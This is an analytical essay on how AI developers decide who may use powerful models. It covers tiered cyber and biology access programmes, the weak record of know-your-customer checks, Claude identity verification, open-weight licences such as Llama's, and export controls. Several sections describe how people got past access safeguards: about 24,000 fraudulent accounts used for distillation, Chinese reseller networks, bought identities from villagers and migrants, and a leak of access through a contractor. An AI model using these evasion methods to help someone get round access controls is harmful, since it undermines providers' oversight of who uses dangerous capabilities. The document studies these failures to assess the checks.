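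Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier. After approval, the administrator in the two upper tiers can add only members of the team named in the application. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

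Monitoring depends on stored data, so Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their prompts and answers, though some customers with an existing exemption can avoid this. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic and OpenAI also try to stop participants from passing access on to other deployers. OpenAI forbids participants to resell Daybreak or build it into products for customers. Anthropic lets a security firm with separate approval use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

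Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI was stricter in August, when it allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification.

The life sciences programmes rely more on declared purpose. Applicants must give details of their organisation and its proposed uses in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI's first principle for access to GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, is that the applicant does legitimate scientific research. Anthropic's Fable models refuse professional biology queries, so scientists who need such help have to apply for Mythos through a programme that Anthropic developed with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newest Mythos model was available only to American organisations in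 September, so organisations from other countries could not get it even with a good record and a good purpose.

These criteria are better at detecting impostors than abusers. A CVE credit proves that a firm can find flaws, which a spyware company can also do. Anthropic's published list of evidence includes nothing about complaints, lawsuits or previous misuse, even for a government team that applies to carry out break-in tests. OpenAI goes further by granting some access based on status. Since September, under the policy in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified US federal, state, local or tribal government body qualifies for Daybreak Blue, so a police department with a history of illegal surveillance qualifies as readily as a water authority. The risk is modest because Blue covers defensive work. For Red, which government bodies can request, OpenAI should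 ask what the agency did with earlier tools.

### Evidence of benefit and abuse

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

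Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to software maintainers, and 75 had a fix by late May. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's figures with its public ledger in September and found 202 fixes for 26,153 findings. Anthropic had reported another 2,096 findings to maintainers, but these had no confirmed fix. Maintainers rated about half of the flaws serious, while Claude had rated 92% serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but others can repeat the count from the ledger.

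These low figures mostly concern open-source code, which volunteers often maintain. Companies fixing their own software can move faster, as Mozilla did. But open-source software has too few people to make repairs, and this shortage has used up much of the defenders' head start there. The figures also cannot show whether picking 200 organisations worked better than admitting thousands would have. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

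The clearest known failure involved people who had never applied. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview the day it was announced, partly through one member's work for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. A programme with 200 member organisations may have thousands of users, and vetting an organisation reveals little about each of its staff and contractors. A better measure of whether the selection works would be how many approved users each company has removed for misuse, and how it caught them.

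### Whether the programmes favour large firms

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Security companies compete on what they can find, so a company that gets the strongest model first can take customers from competitors. An invitation-only scheme is especially open to the objection that it gives some companies an unfair advantage, because the developer already knows the large companies, some of which are its customers or investors.

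A good defence of how Glasswing started is that a developer that can safely admit only 50 organisations should begin with those whose software the most people depend on, many of which will be large. A repair to a widely used browser also protects small businesses outside the programme. But this defence covers only a company's work on its own widely used software. It does not justify giving one security vendor a better product to sell than its rivals have, and it weakens as the developer becomes able to admit more people. In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the most advanced tools.

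Both companies have since made defensive access much easier to get. Individuals can apply to either. AppSec Santa (2026) described an independent researcher who was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, and OpenAI has announced a $1 billion commitment that includes subsidised access and training for frontline defenders.

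The objection still applies to the more powerful tiers. A skilled tester who works alone cannot apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red as an individual. A small firm without an accreditation, a CVE credit or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Every Red Team applicant must also attest to security controls such as background checks and company-controlled devices, which cost a three-person firm proportionally more than they cost a bank. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

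Some of these requirements justify the burden they impose, because a stolen account is as useful to an attacker at a small firm as at a large one. The CVE route is the fairest, because a new firm can earn a credit by finding a real flaw and reporting it responsibly. Developers could extend this idea to people who work alone by giving them Red-level access for a single authorised test, which the system's owner would confirm and the developer would monitor closely. A tester who completed several of these tests without trouble would have a track record the developer had observed directly.

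## Whether identity and customer checks work

A developer that screens applicants by ownership, track record or purpose needs facts that some of them will want to hide. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to uncover those facts. Banks and company agents have run these checks for decades. A few countries have made them work, but the overall results are much less encouraging than *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests when it calls applying KYC to AI computing power "a natural extension of its success in finance".

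### The five parts of a check

Financial know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarises FATF's Recommendation 10 as requiring institutions to verify a client's identity, identify the beneficial owners (the people who actually control a company, even if others are named on the paperwork) and understand the purpose of the relationship. Banks must also monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions to the authorities.

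| Part of the check | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Recipient conditions that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | That a real person holds a genuine document | Where the person lives, and who will use the account | Nationality; a person's track record |
| Beneficial ownership | Which people control a company | Influence without ownership; owners who use stand-ins | Ownership; regime type, if a state controls the buyer |
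| Purpose | What the customer has put in writing | Whether it is true | Declared purpose |
| Continuing monitoring | What the account does | Who sends the requests, if they come through a reseller | Declared purpose; track record on the service |
| Reporting | That another seller or an authority has raised a concern | Anything nobody noticed | Track record with other suppliers |

Anthropic's checks on Claude users only partly cover the facts its access rules depend on. It asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, and asks the person applying for photo identification. Its published list of requirements does not include the organisation's owners, although Anthropic needs to know who they are to apply its rule on Chinese-controlled companies. An individual's passport shows citizenship, but Anthropic's regional rule depends on where the person is.

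Chip exporters also have trouble identifying who owns their customers. They typically collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The paper recommends more thorough checks in high-risk cases but warns that automated screening can still miss buyers who hide behind complex corporate structures.

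### Shopping for an anonymous company

The best evidence on whether sellers carry out these checks comes from an experiment with shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. FATF's rules require that authorities be able to trace such a company to its real owner, so in practice the firms that set up companies have to collect proof of identity.

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. Each email asked for a company, stressed confidentiality and asked which documents the firm would need. They varied the customer at random. Some emails came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark. Others came from someone who worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or from a citizen of a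 country associated with terrorism who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. In the international part of the study, the harmless customer had to approach an average of 11 to 12 firms to get an offer of an untraceable company. The customer who looked corrupt had to approach about the same number, and the one who looked like a terrorist financier about 18. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality lowered the share that asked for certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%.

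Compliance was worst in some of the countries that had promoted the rules. In the American part of the study, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international part. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries, and compliance was near-perfect in several countries that regulate company agents. The checks can therefore work when a regulator licenses the sellers, inspects their files and penalises those that don't comply.

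*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reported a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches. The share of approaches that produced an offer without any identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that produced a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers had searched harder for firms the second time, so the two groups differ and the apparent weakening of checks may not be real. But the results showed no sign of improvement after a decade in which governments had tightened the rules.

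Public registers of beneficial owners were a popular reform in that decade, but as of 2022 their entries were not verified. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. A developer that checked a customer's ownership against such a register would have learned only what the customer had chosen to declare.

The experiment probably overstates how well the checks work, because the researchers counted a firm as compliant if it asked for certified documents. They did not test whether the firm would have noticed if a passport belonged to someone paid to lend it.

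It also shows how much shopping around helps a buyer. If every firm independently had an 8.4% chance of offering an untraceable company, the average in the international part, someone who wrote to 30 firms would have a 93% chance of getting at least one offer. A developer that is the only source of its model is in a stronger position, but it loses much of that advantage if cloud hosts and resellers also sell access and some check less carefully.

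### Laundered money and synthetic DNA

Estimates suggest that the financial rules stop very little criminal money. In 2011 the United Nations put the success rate of money-laundering controls at 0.2%, according to interest.co.nz. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimated an impact of less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his figures of about $3 billion recovered each year out of $3 trillion, at a cost to banks and other businesses of more than $300 billion. An EU report gave a higher range, with seized funds equal to between 2.2% and 4.4% of illicit revenues, according to Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*.

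All these numbers are unreliable. Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* found that most member states kept no central statistics on seizures, and that estimates of criminal proceeds rested on many assumptions. The numbers are also the wrong measure for judging KYC because they leave out deterrence. If a bank's questions put off a launderer before he opens an account, there is nothing to seize, and the success rate does not change.

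Evidence on the total amount of laundering would be more useful. In *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (2026), El Khoury, a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, writes that decades of effort have not meaningfully reduced laundering, and that its scale is still broadly consistent with old estimates of 2 to 5% of world GDP. A modest reduction could go unnoticed in a range that wide, but a large one probably would not.

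Companies that make DNA to order offer a closer comparison with AI, because most buyers put their products to good use but a few could use them to cause a catastrophe. Many of these companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. Kevin Esvelt's *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* describes how his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether companies would supply genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Those 36 included 12 of the 13 members of an industry consortium committed to screening, so members did hardly any better than other providers.

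Only one company detected a hazard, and it asked for proof of biosafety approval. The others presumably had no reason to question the customer. When a seller investigates only buyers whose requests look dangerous, its customer check can't catch anyone whose request it wrongly judged to be safe. The same weakness affects AI developers that ask for identification selectively.

### Identity checks on Claude

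In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government-issued photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, calls Claude the first major consumer AI service to check identity this thoroughly. Users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities or when routine checks flag their account. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents. Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as to decide an appeal, and says it does not train models on them.

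Anthropic's help page gives no figures for how many people the company has checked or refused. Qian's experience suggests that the checks miss some users, since she wrote that she could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering one. Persona does catch a lot of fraud. In the first half of 2026, it analysed more than 27 million selfies that companies in various industries had rejected as fraudulent, according to Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. About three-quarters of the attempts did not involve AI-generated images. These figures cover only the frauds that somebody noticed, so they don't measure how many were missed.

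The checks may also reject people whom Anthropic's rules allow. In October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from users who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was a paying customer living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's regional policy lists supported countries and does not mention citizenship.

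The users' accounts of being banned are fairly consistent, but the link to their passports is only an inference. A letter to the user in Georgia cited "a large number of signals" that he had violated the usage policy, without naming the violation. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists several grounds for a ban after verification, including creating an account from an unsupported location, which some of these users may have done before emigrating. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its article. Some holders of Chinese passports lost access while others kept it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

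If the passports were the reason, Anthropic was using citizenship as a proxy for location. This mistake most harms emigrants, many of whom left Russia because of its government. Anthropic could correct it by asking for a visa or residence permit, but it would then have to collect another sensitive document.

### The 24,000 accounts

The largest documented evasion of Anthropic's rules came before the identity checks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they wanted to train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation.

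| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | Anthropic's stated grounds for blaming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
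| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic expressed high confidence in these attributions and said that industry partners had, in some cases, seen the same actors on their own platforms. It described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic also competes with all three and argued that the findings strengthened the case for chip export controls, which it already supported. However, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI and Google are also competitors, but they were describing their own systems.

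Anthropic's account includes no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, and none of them appears to have answered the accusations publicly. Others argue on their behalf that American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet. That matters for whether the companies did anything wrong, but not for whether Anthropic's checks worked. How much the Chinese models improved as a result is also unknown. Just Security, which favours sanctions against the three companies, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside.

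The sign-up checks failed. The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, which could pass for the work of one busy programmer. Anthropic found the campaigns through monitoring, because thousands of accounts were sending similar prompts in coordinated patterns. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

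New accounts replaced banned ones within hours, so detection did not end the problem. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational, start-up and security-research accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most, and by sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. This sharing is a voluntary version of the reporting that banks must do by law. Without it, an organisation caught by one developer could sign up with another without being recognised.

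### Reselling Claude in China

Anthropic and the White House, in an April memo, described networks of false accounts as a tool of Chinese AI companies. Qian argues that this misunderstands a much larger market. Resellers buy or assemble access to Claude abroad and pass their customers' requests through it, often for about a tenth of the official price. Their customers include professors, students, hobbyists and software engineers, most of whom just want a better coding assistant. The trade is fairly open. One occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were resellers, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

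Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company uses a range of detection systems, including identity verification, and works to disrupt the resellers' networks (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*).

Customers who buy access at low prices may not get the model they paid for. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, which found that many secretly substituted other models. What the resellers sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00% on a medical benchmark, compared with 83.82% for the real model, so a customer who relied on it for medical questions could be harmed. The audit covers resellers of several models, so it does not show how often people who pay for Claude get something else.

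Other parts of Qian's account, which draws partly on informal conversations, are less certain. Chinese developers described resellers that make their real profit by selling customers' prompts and answers as training data, but she could not verify how common this is or who buys the data. Collections of Claude's reasoning do circulate publicly, but their source is unclear. She also could not establish how much of the supply depends on stolen credit cards. Her warning that a terrorist could plausibly use the same methods is reasonable, but she gives no case of it.

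If Qian is right about the customers, most of the people who get past Anthropic's restrictions are harmless, so the number of evaders is a poor measure of the danger. But it does show how little the developer may know about who is using its model. When a request comes through a reseller, the developer sees the reseller's account, and closing that account does not identify the person who made the request.

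Stricter identity checks have created a demand for real people's faces and documents. In November, Antipov reported on a viral post by someone who claimed to have ridden a motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to complete checks for Claude accounts. A Hong Kong news site found advertisements for accounts in Indonesians' names at 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340), depending on the subscription. Nobody has independently confirmed that the villagers' accounts were sold. *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* (Antipov, 2026) reports that intermediaries in Russia charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles and recruit migrants from Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan at building sites.

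### What an imperfect check is worth

Defenders of such checks can accept all this and reply that imperfect checks can still be useful because they make misuse harder, limit its scale and leave evidence. The checks on Claude do each of these to some extent.

How much identity checks add to a misuser's costs depends on how many accounts the misuser needs. At the advertised prices, 24,000 accounts in other people's names would cost between 8.4 million and 57.6 million yuan, or about $1.2 million to $8 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but finding so many willing people would take time, the price would probably rise, and the sellers do not guarantee that the accounts will last. An intruder who wants help with one attack needs only one account. Identity checks are therefore a better defence against distillation than against a lone attacker, who could do serious damage with a few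 hundred requests.

An identity bought from a villager in Sumatra leads investigators to the villager instead of the customer who used it. The clues that helped Anthropic in February were shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical data about requests, which it could gather without identity documents. Those documents are more useful for holding honest customers to their promises or stopping banned users from returning under the same name.

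Under the decision rule, the value of a check depends heavily on e, the share of refusals that keep someone out. In the earlier vetting example, the check stopped 20 of 100 misusers. If bought identities let nine in ten of those it caught get in anyway, instead of half, it would stop only four. For the check to be worthwhile, the average misuser would then have to do about 248 times as much harm as each wrongly refused person loses, up from about 50. The check may still be worthwhile for a model that can help shut down a hospital, but it isn't for one that mostly helps people write spreadsheets.

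The economics of DNA screening support this reasoning. Almost every provider failed Esvelt's test, yet *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that put the security benefit of screening at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Screening that often fails can still be worth its cost, because preventing even a small share of pandemics would be worth a great deal. The estimate depends on how often attacks would happen without screening, which nobody knows. RAND's study of EU screening modelled attackers who try repeatedly to evade it, which is a more realistic assumption than most studies make.

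The rule leaves out the burden on harmless people who pass. All 9,900 of them in the example have to hand over a document and perhaps an image of their face, and trust companies to keep both secure. If we value each person's time and risk at $5, and the harm of a wrongful refusal at $500, the threshold rises by 10%. The true figure may be lower than $5 for most users, but it could be far higher for a dissident whose government could obtain the records, and she might sensibly avoid the service. Forrester expects some users to move to services that ask for no identification, or to run models on their own machines.

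People who sell their identities may be harmed the most. Qian points to an earlier black market in iris scans for Worldcoin, a digital identity project, in which scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. A trader who has images of someone's face and their documents can reuse them to open fraudulent bank accounts or take out loans, and the police may pursue the person whose identity was used. The traders are responsible for this, but a developer increases demand for these identities each time it extends face checks to another group of ordinary users.

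This is a good reason to ask for documents only where they protect something important. Someone who wants a summary of a football match does not need to show a passport, as Forrester also argues. A developer could check the identity of people who want dangerous capabilities or very heavy use, and rely on monitoring for everyone else. It should require companies to prove who owns them, since a registration number alone does not show this.

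Developers could also test their checks the way Findley and colleagues tested company agents. They could hire people to apply for access under false pretences, both directly and through cloud hosts and authorised resellers, and publish how many got through. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* proposes a similar standard for DNA, under which 90% of providers would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

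## Open weights, where no single recipient can be refused

None of these checks works on a model that anyone can download. A developer that publishes weights gives them to the hospital and the spyware company alike. It can still consider who is likely to use the model, but only when making a single decision for everybody, which is whether to publish the weights now, publish them later, release a weaker version, or withhold them.

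### One decision for a million users

The decision rule still works if the group is everyone who would use the weights. Suppose a developer expects a million users. Of these, 99 are fraudsters who would each do $10,000 of damage, and one is a foreign military intelligence unit that would do $200 million. Most of the harmless users could use the developer's hosted version instead, so keeping the weights private would cost harmless users only $50 each on average, or about $50 million in total.

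If half the fraudsters would find another model, withholding the weights prevents about $500,000 of fraud, a hundredth of that cost. So the decision depends on how likely the intelligence unit is to find a comparable model. If the chance is 50%, withholding the weights prevents $100 million of damage on average and is worthwhile. If the chance is 95%, the figure falls to $10 million, and the developer should publish. The benefit equals the cost when the chance is about 75%.

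The numbers are invented, but they show how one user in a million can determine whether everyone else gets the weights. With hosted access, a developer that recognised that unit could refuse it with almost no effect on anyone else.

Delaying a release by six months postpones the benefits as well as the harm, so delay alone doesn't change which is larger. Delay is worthwhile when the first months are the most dangerous, for example because the model can find software flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

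A weaker version of a model can be safer to release than a strong one trained to refuse dangerous requests, because users can easily undo that training, while an ability the model never had is harder to add. The developer's choice of size also affects who can use the model, but it often excludes the wrong people. An army can buy the hardware to run a very large model, while a dissident with a laptop can't. A small model is useful to the dissident, but also to the petty fraudster.

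### Licences that forbid particular uses

Some developers publish weights under a licence that limits who may use them and for what. The best-known example is the licence for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. In 2024, any service with more than 700 million users needed Meta's permission to use Llama, a condition on the recipient that affected only a handful of very large companies. Meta's terms also prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", which is a condition on the purpose.

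A licence relies on the threat of a lawsuit. An American company with lawyers and shareholders will usually take that seriously, but a foreign intelligence service has little reason to. Licence terms therefore mostly restrain the users a developer has least reason to fear. But they can still do some good. For example, a software firm that wants to sell a surveillance product openly may choose a different model to avoid a dispute.

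Restrictions also weaken a developer's claim to openness. Llama did not meet the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that oversees the term, partly because of its limits on use (Fortune, 2024). The Linux Foundation's definition likewise requires that anyone be able to reuse and improve a model, so a developer that excludes armies can't satisfy it.

RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, gives a more hopeful account of safeguards for open models. It cites Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that detects harmful outputs, and the usage restrictions on BLOOM, a model developed by a group of volunteers. But Llama Guard is a separate program, so although it helps careful deployers avoid accidents, someone who wants harmful output can run Llama on their own computer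 without it.

### ChatBIT

Reuters reported the best-documented breach of such a licence on 1 November 2024. According to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), six Chinese researchers had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They designed ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions for operational decisions, and they hoped to explore uses in strategic planning and command later.

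They fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, training it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Accounts differ on whether the model belonged to the first or second generation of Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes low-rank adaptation, which makes such work cheap by adding small sets of numbers to a model's existing layers and training only those.

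The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot, on standard scores for translation and summaries. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the laboratory's work correctly and Vicuna did not. This is a modest achievement, since that work is largely public knowledge. The comparison also doesn't show what the PLA gained from Llama, because Vicuna is built on Llama too. To measure that gain, the researchers would have had to compare ChatBIT with the best tool they could have made without Meta's weights.

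Other Chinese groups had been experimenting with Llama. Cheung describes work at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a large defence company, that used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar and a second AI system to make rapid adjustments. In a simulation, this combination raised the jamming success score by roughly 25 to 31%. Researchers at Norinco, an arms manufacturer under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control the simulated forces in military exercises. Police in the city of Yueqing were studying whether similar models could summarise incident reports and help decide which calls to answer first.

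Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A fuller version of the story in the Ghanaian Times, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, adds a Meta spokesperson's statement that a single, outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI.

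The first reply is true but has no practical effect, because Meta could not take the model back. The second amounts to arguing that the researchers could have used another model, and that argument is stronger now than it was in 2024. The researchers chose Llama then over the other models they could get, which suggests that it had some advantage for them, but today they could download a far better model from a Chinese company.

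Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, also doubted that ChatBIT amounted to much, because its 100,000 training records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) used to train other models. This comparison is misleading because Meta had already done the expensive training, and fine-tuning needs little extra data. That is why open weights are so useful to both harmless and harmful users.

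The licence did not stop military researchers from using the model, but the case does not prove that anyone was harmed. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities, and the researchers did not say whether the military had put it into service. The case also does not show how common such use is, because outsiders learned about ChatBIT from a paper its makers published, and a secret project would have produced no such paper.

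### Meta's exception for American defence

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* and named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the drone maker Anduril. Some of the work was mundane, such as helping aircraft technicians search maintenance documents, but Scale AI, a data company, was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. NDTV reported that Meta made the same exception for agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

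Meta could hardly have arranged 14 partnerships over a weekend, so it was probably not responding to the embarrassment, despite the timing. Clegg's stated reason was that a global standard for open models would probably emerge with or without the United States, and that it should reflect democratic values.

The exception replaced a ban on all military use with a condition based on the recipient's nationality and alliances. This mattered to Lockheed Martin, which would otherwise have had to respect the ban or risk a dispute with Meta, but not to the PLA, which had already ignored the ban. Until November 2024, then, Meta's terms had mainly restrained the US military and its suppliers. Someone who objects to all military AI could reasonably regret the change, but the old rule is hard to defend as protection against China's military.

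### Export controls that stop at publication

Two months later, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control weights by law. Its AI diffusion rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a threshold the government expected to raise over time. It also applied to models trained abroad on chips that American law already controlled.

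Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, such as Japan and Germany, could generally receive the weights without a licence if they stored the weights securely and outside countries such as China. Officials would normally refuse a licence to companies headquartered anywhere else, including Israel and Singapore.

The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Its guidelines for data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), stated that nothing in them prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An American developer would therefore have needed a licence to give its best model to a bank in Singapore, and would probably not have got one, but could have posted the same model online for the whole world, including China.

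The exemptions made some sense, because controlling copies of a file that anyone can download achieves nothing, and neither does controlling a closed model that is weaker than a free one. Under the second exemption, which put the argument from substitution into law, each powerful open release would have freed some closed models from control, even if the release came from China. But the exemption for published weights also covered the first publication of a model stronger than any other, which is when refusal could have made a difference. The rule's drafters apparently relied on developers not to publish such models, because selling access could earn them more.

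The rule never took effect for most purposes. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections were to the whole rule, and the announcement did not discuss whether the government should control weights. The bureau promised a replacement, but the chip rule of November 2026 removed the category for model weights from the control list.

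By then China had proposed its own controls. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export they would ban or restrict. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws.

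The draft would place few restrictions on open weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The draft also does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps.

| | US diffusion rule, January 2025 | China's draft, October 2026 |
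|---|---|---|
| Weights already published | Exempt | Exempt |
| Publishing new weights | Exempt, however powerful the model | Simplified licensing for restricted technology |
| Sending unpublished weights abroad | Licence, with an exception for companies from the US and 18 allies | Banned or licensed if the technology is listed |
| Hosted access through an API | Allowed | Exempt |
| Does the recipient's country matter? | Yes | The draft targets no specific country |
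| Outcome | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Consultation closed on 15 November 2026 |

The American rule did not cover new releases, while the promise of simplified licensing implies that a Chinese developer may need permission before publishing a model containing restricted technology. Beijing could then stop a release before it happened, which is the only time a control on open weights can work. It is unclear how often it would do so. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download around the time the ministries published the draft.

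Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) described the revision as routine and not directed at any specific country. An official licensing an unpublished model could still treat an American buyer differently from a Pakistani one. For open weights, though, the official, like the developer, could only allow release to everyone or to no one.

### How far behind open models are

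How much a developer achieves by withholding its weights depends largely on how good the alternatives are. The best open models come from China, and estimates of how far they lag behind the most advanced models are fairly consistent. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the Chinese company DeepSeek put its lag at three to six months, which is close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. DeepSeek's V4 model performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February and March.

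DeepSeek has a commercial reason to look close to the leaders, but the British estimate comes from a government institute with no model to sell. Both estimates date from the middle of 2026, and developers in both countries have released stronger models since. The lag may also differ between abilities, so a developer worried about biological weapons should not rely on an estimate for hacking or general performance.

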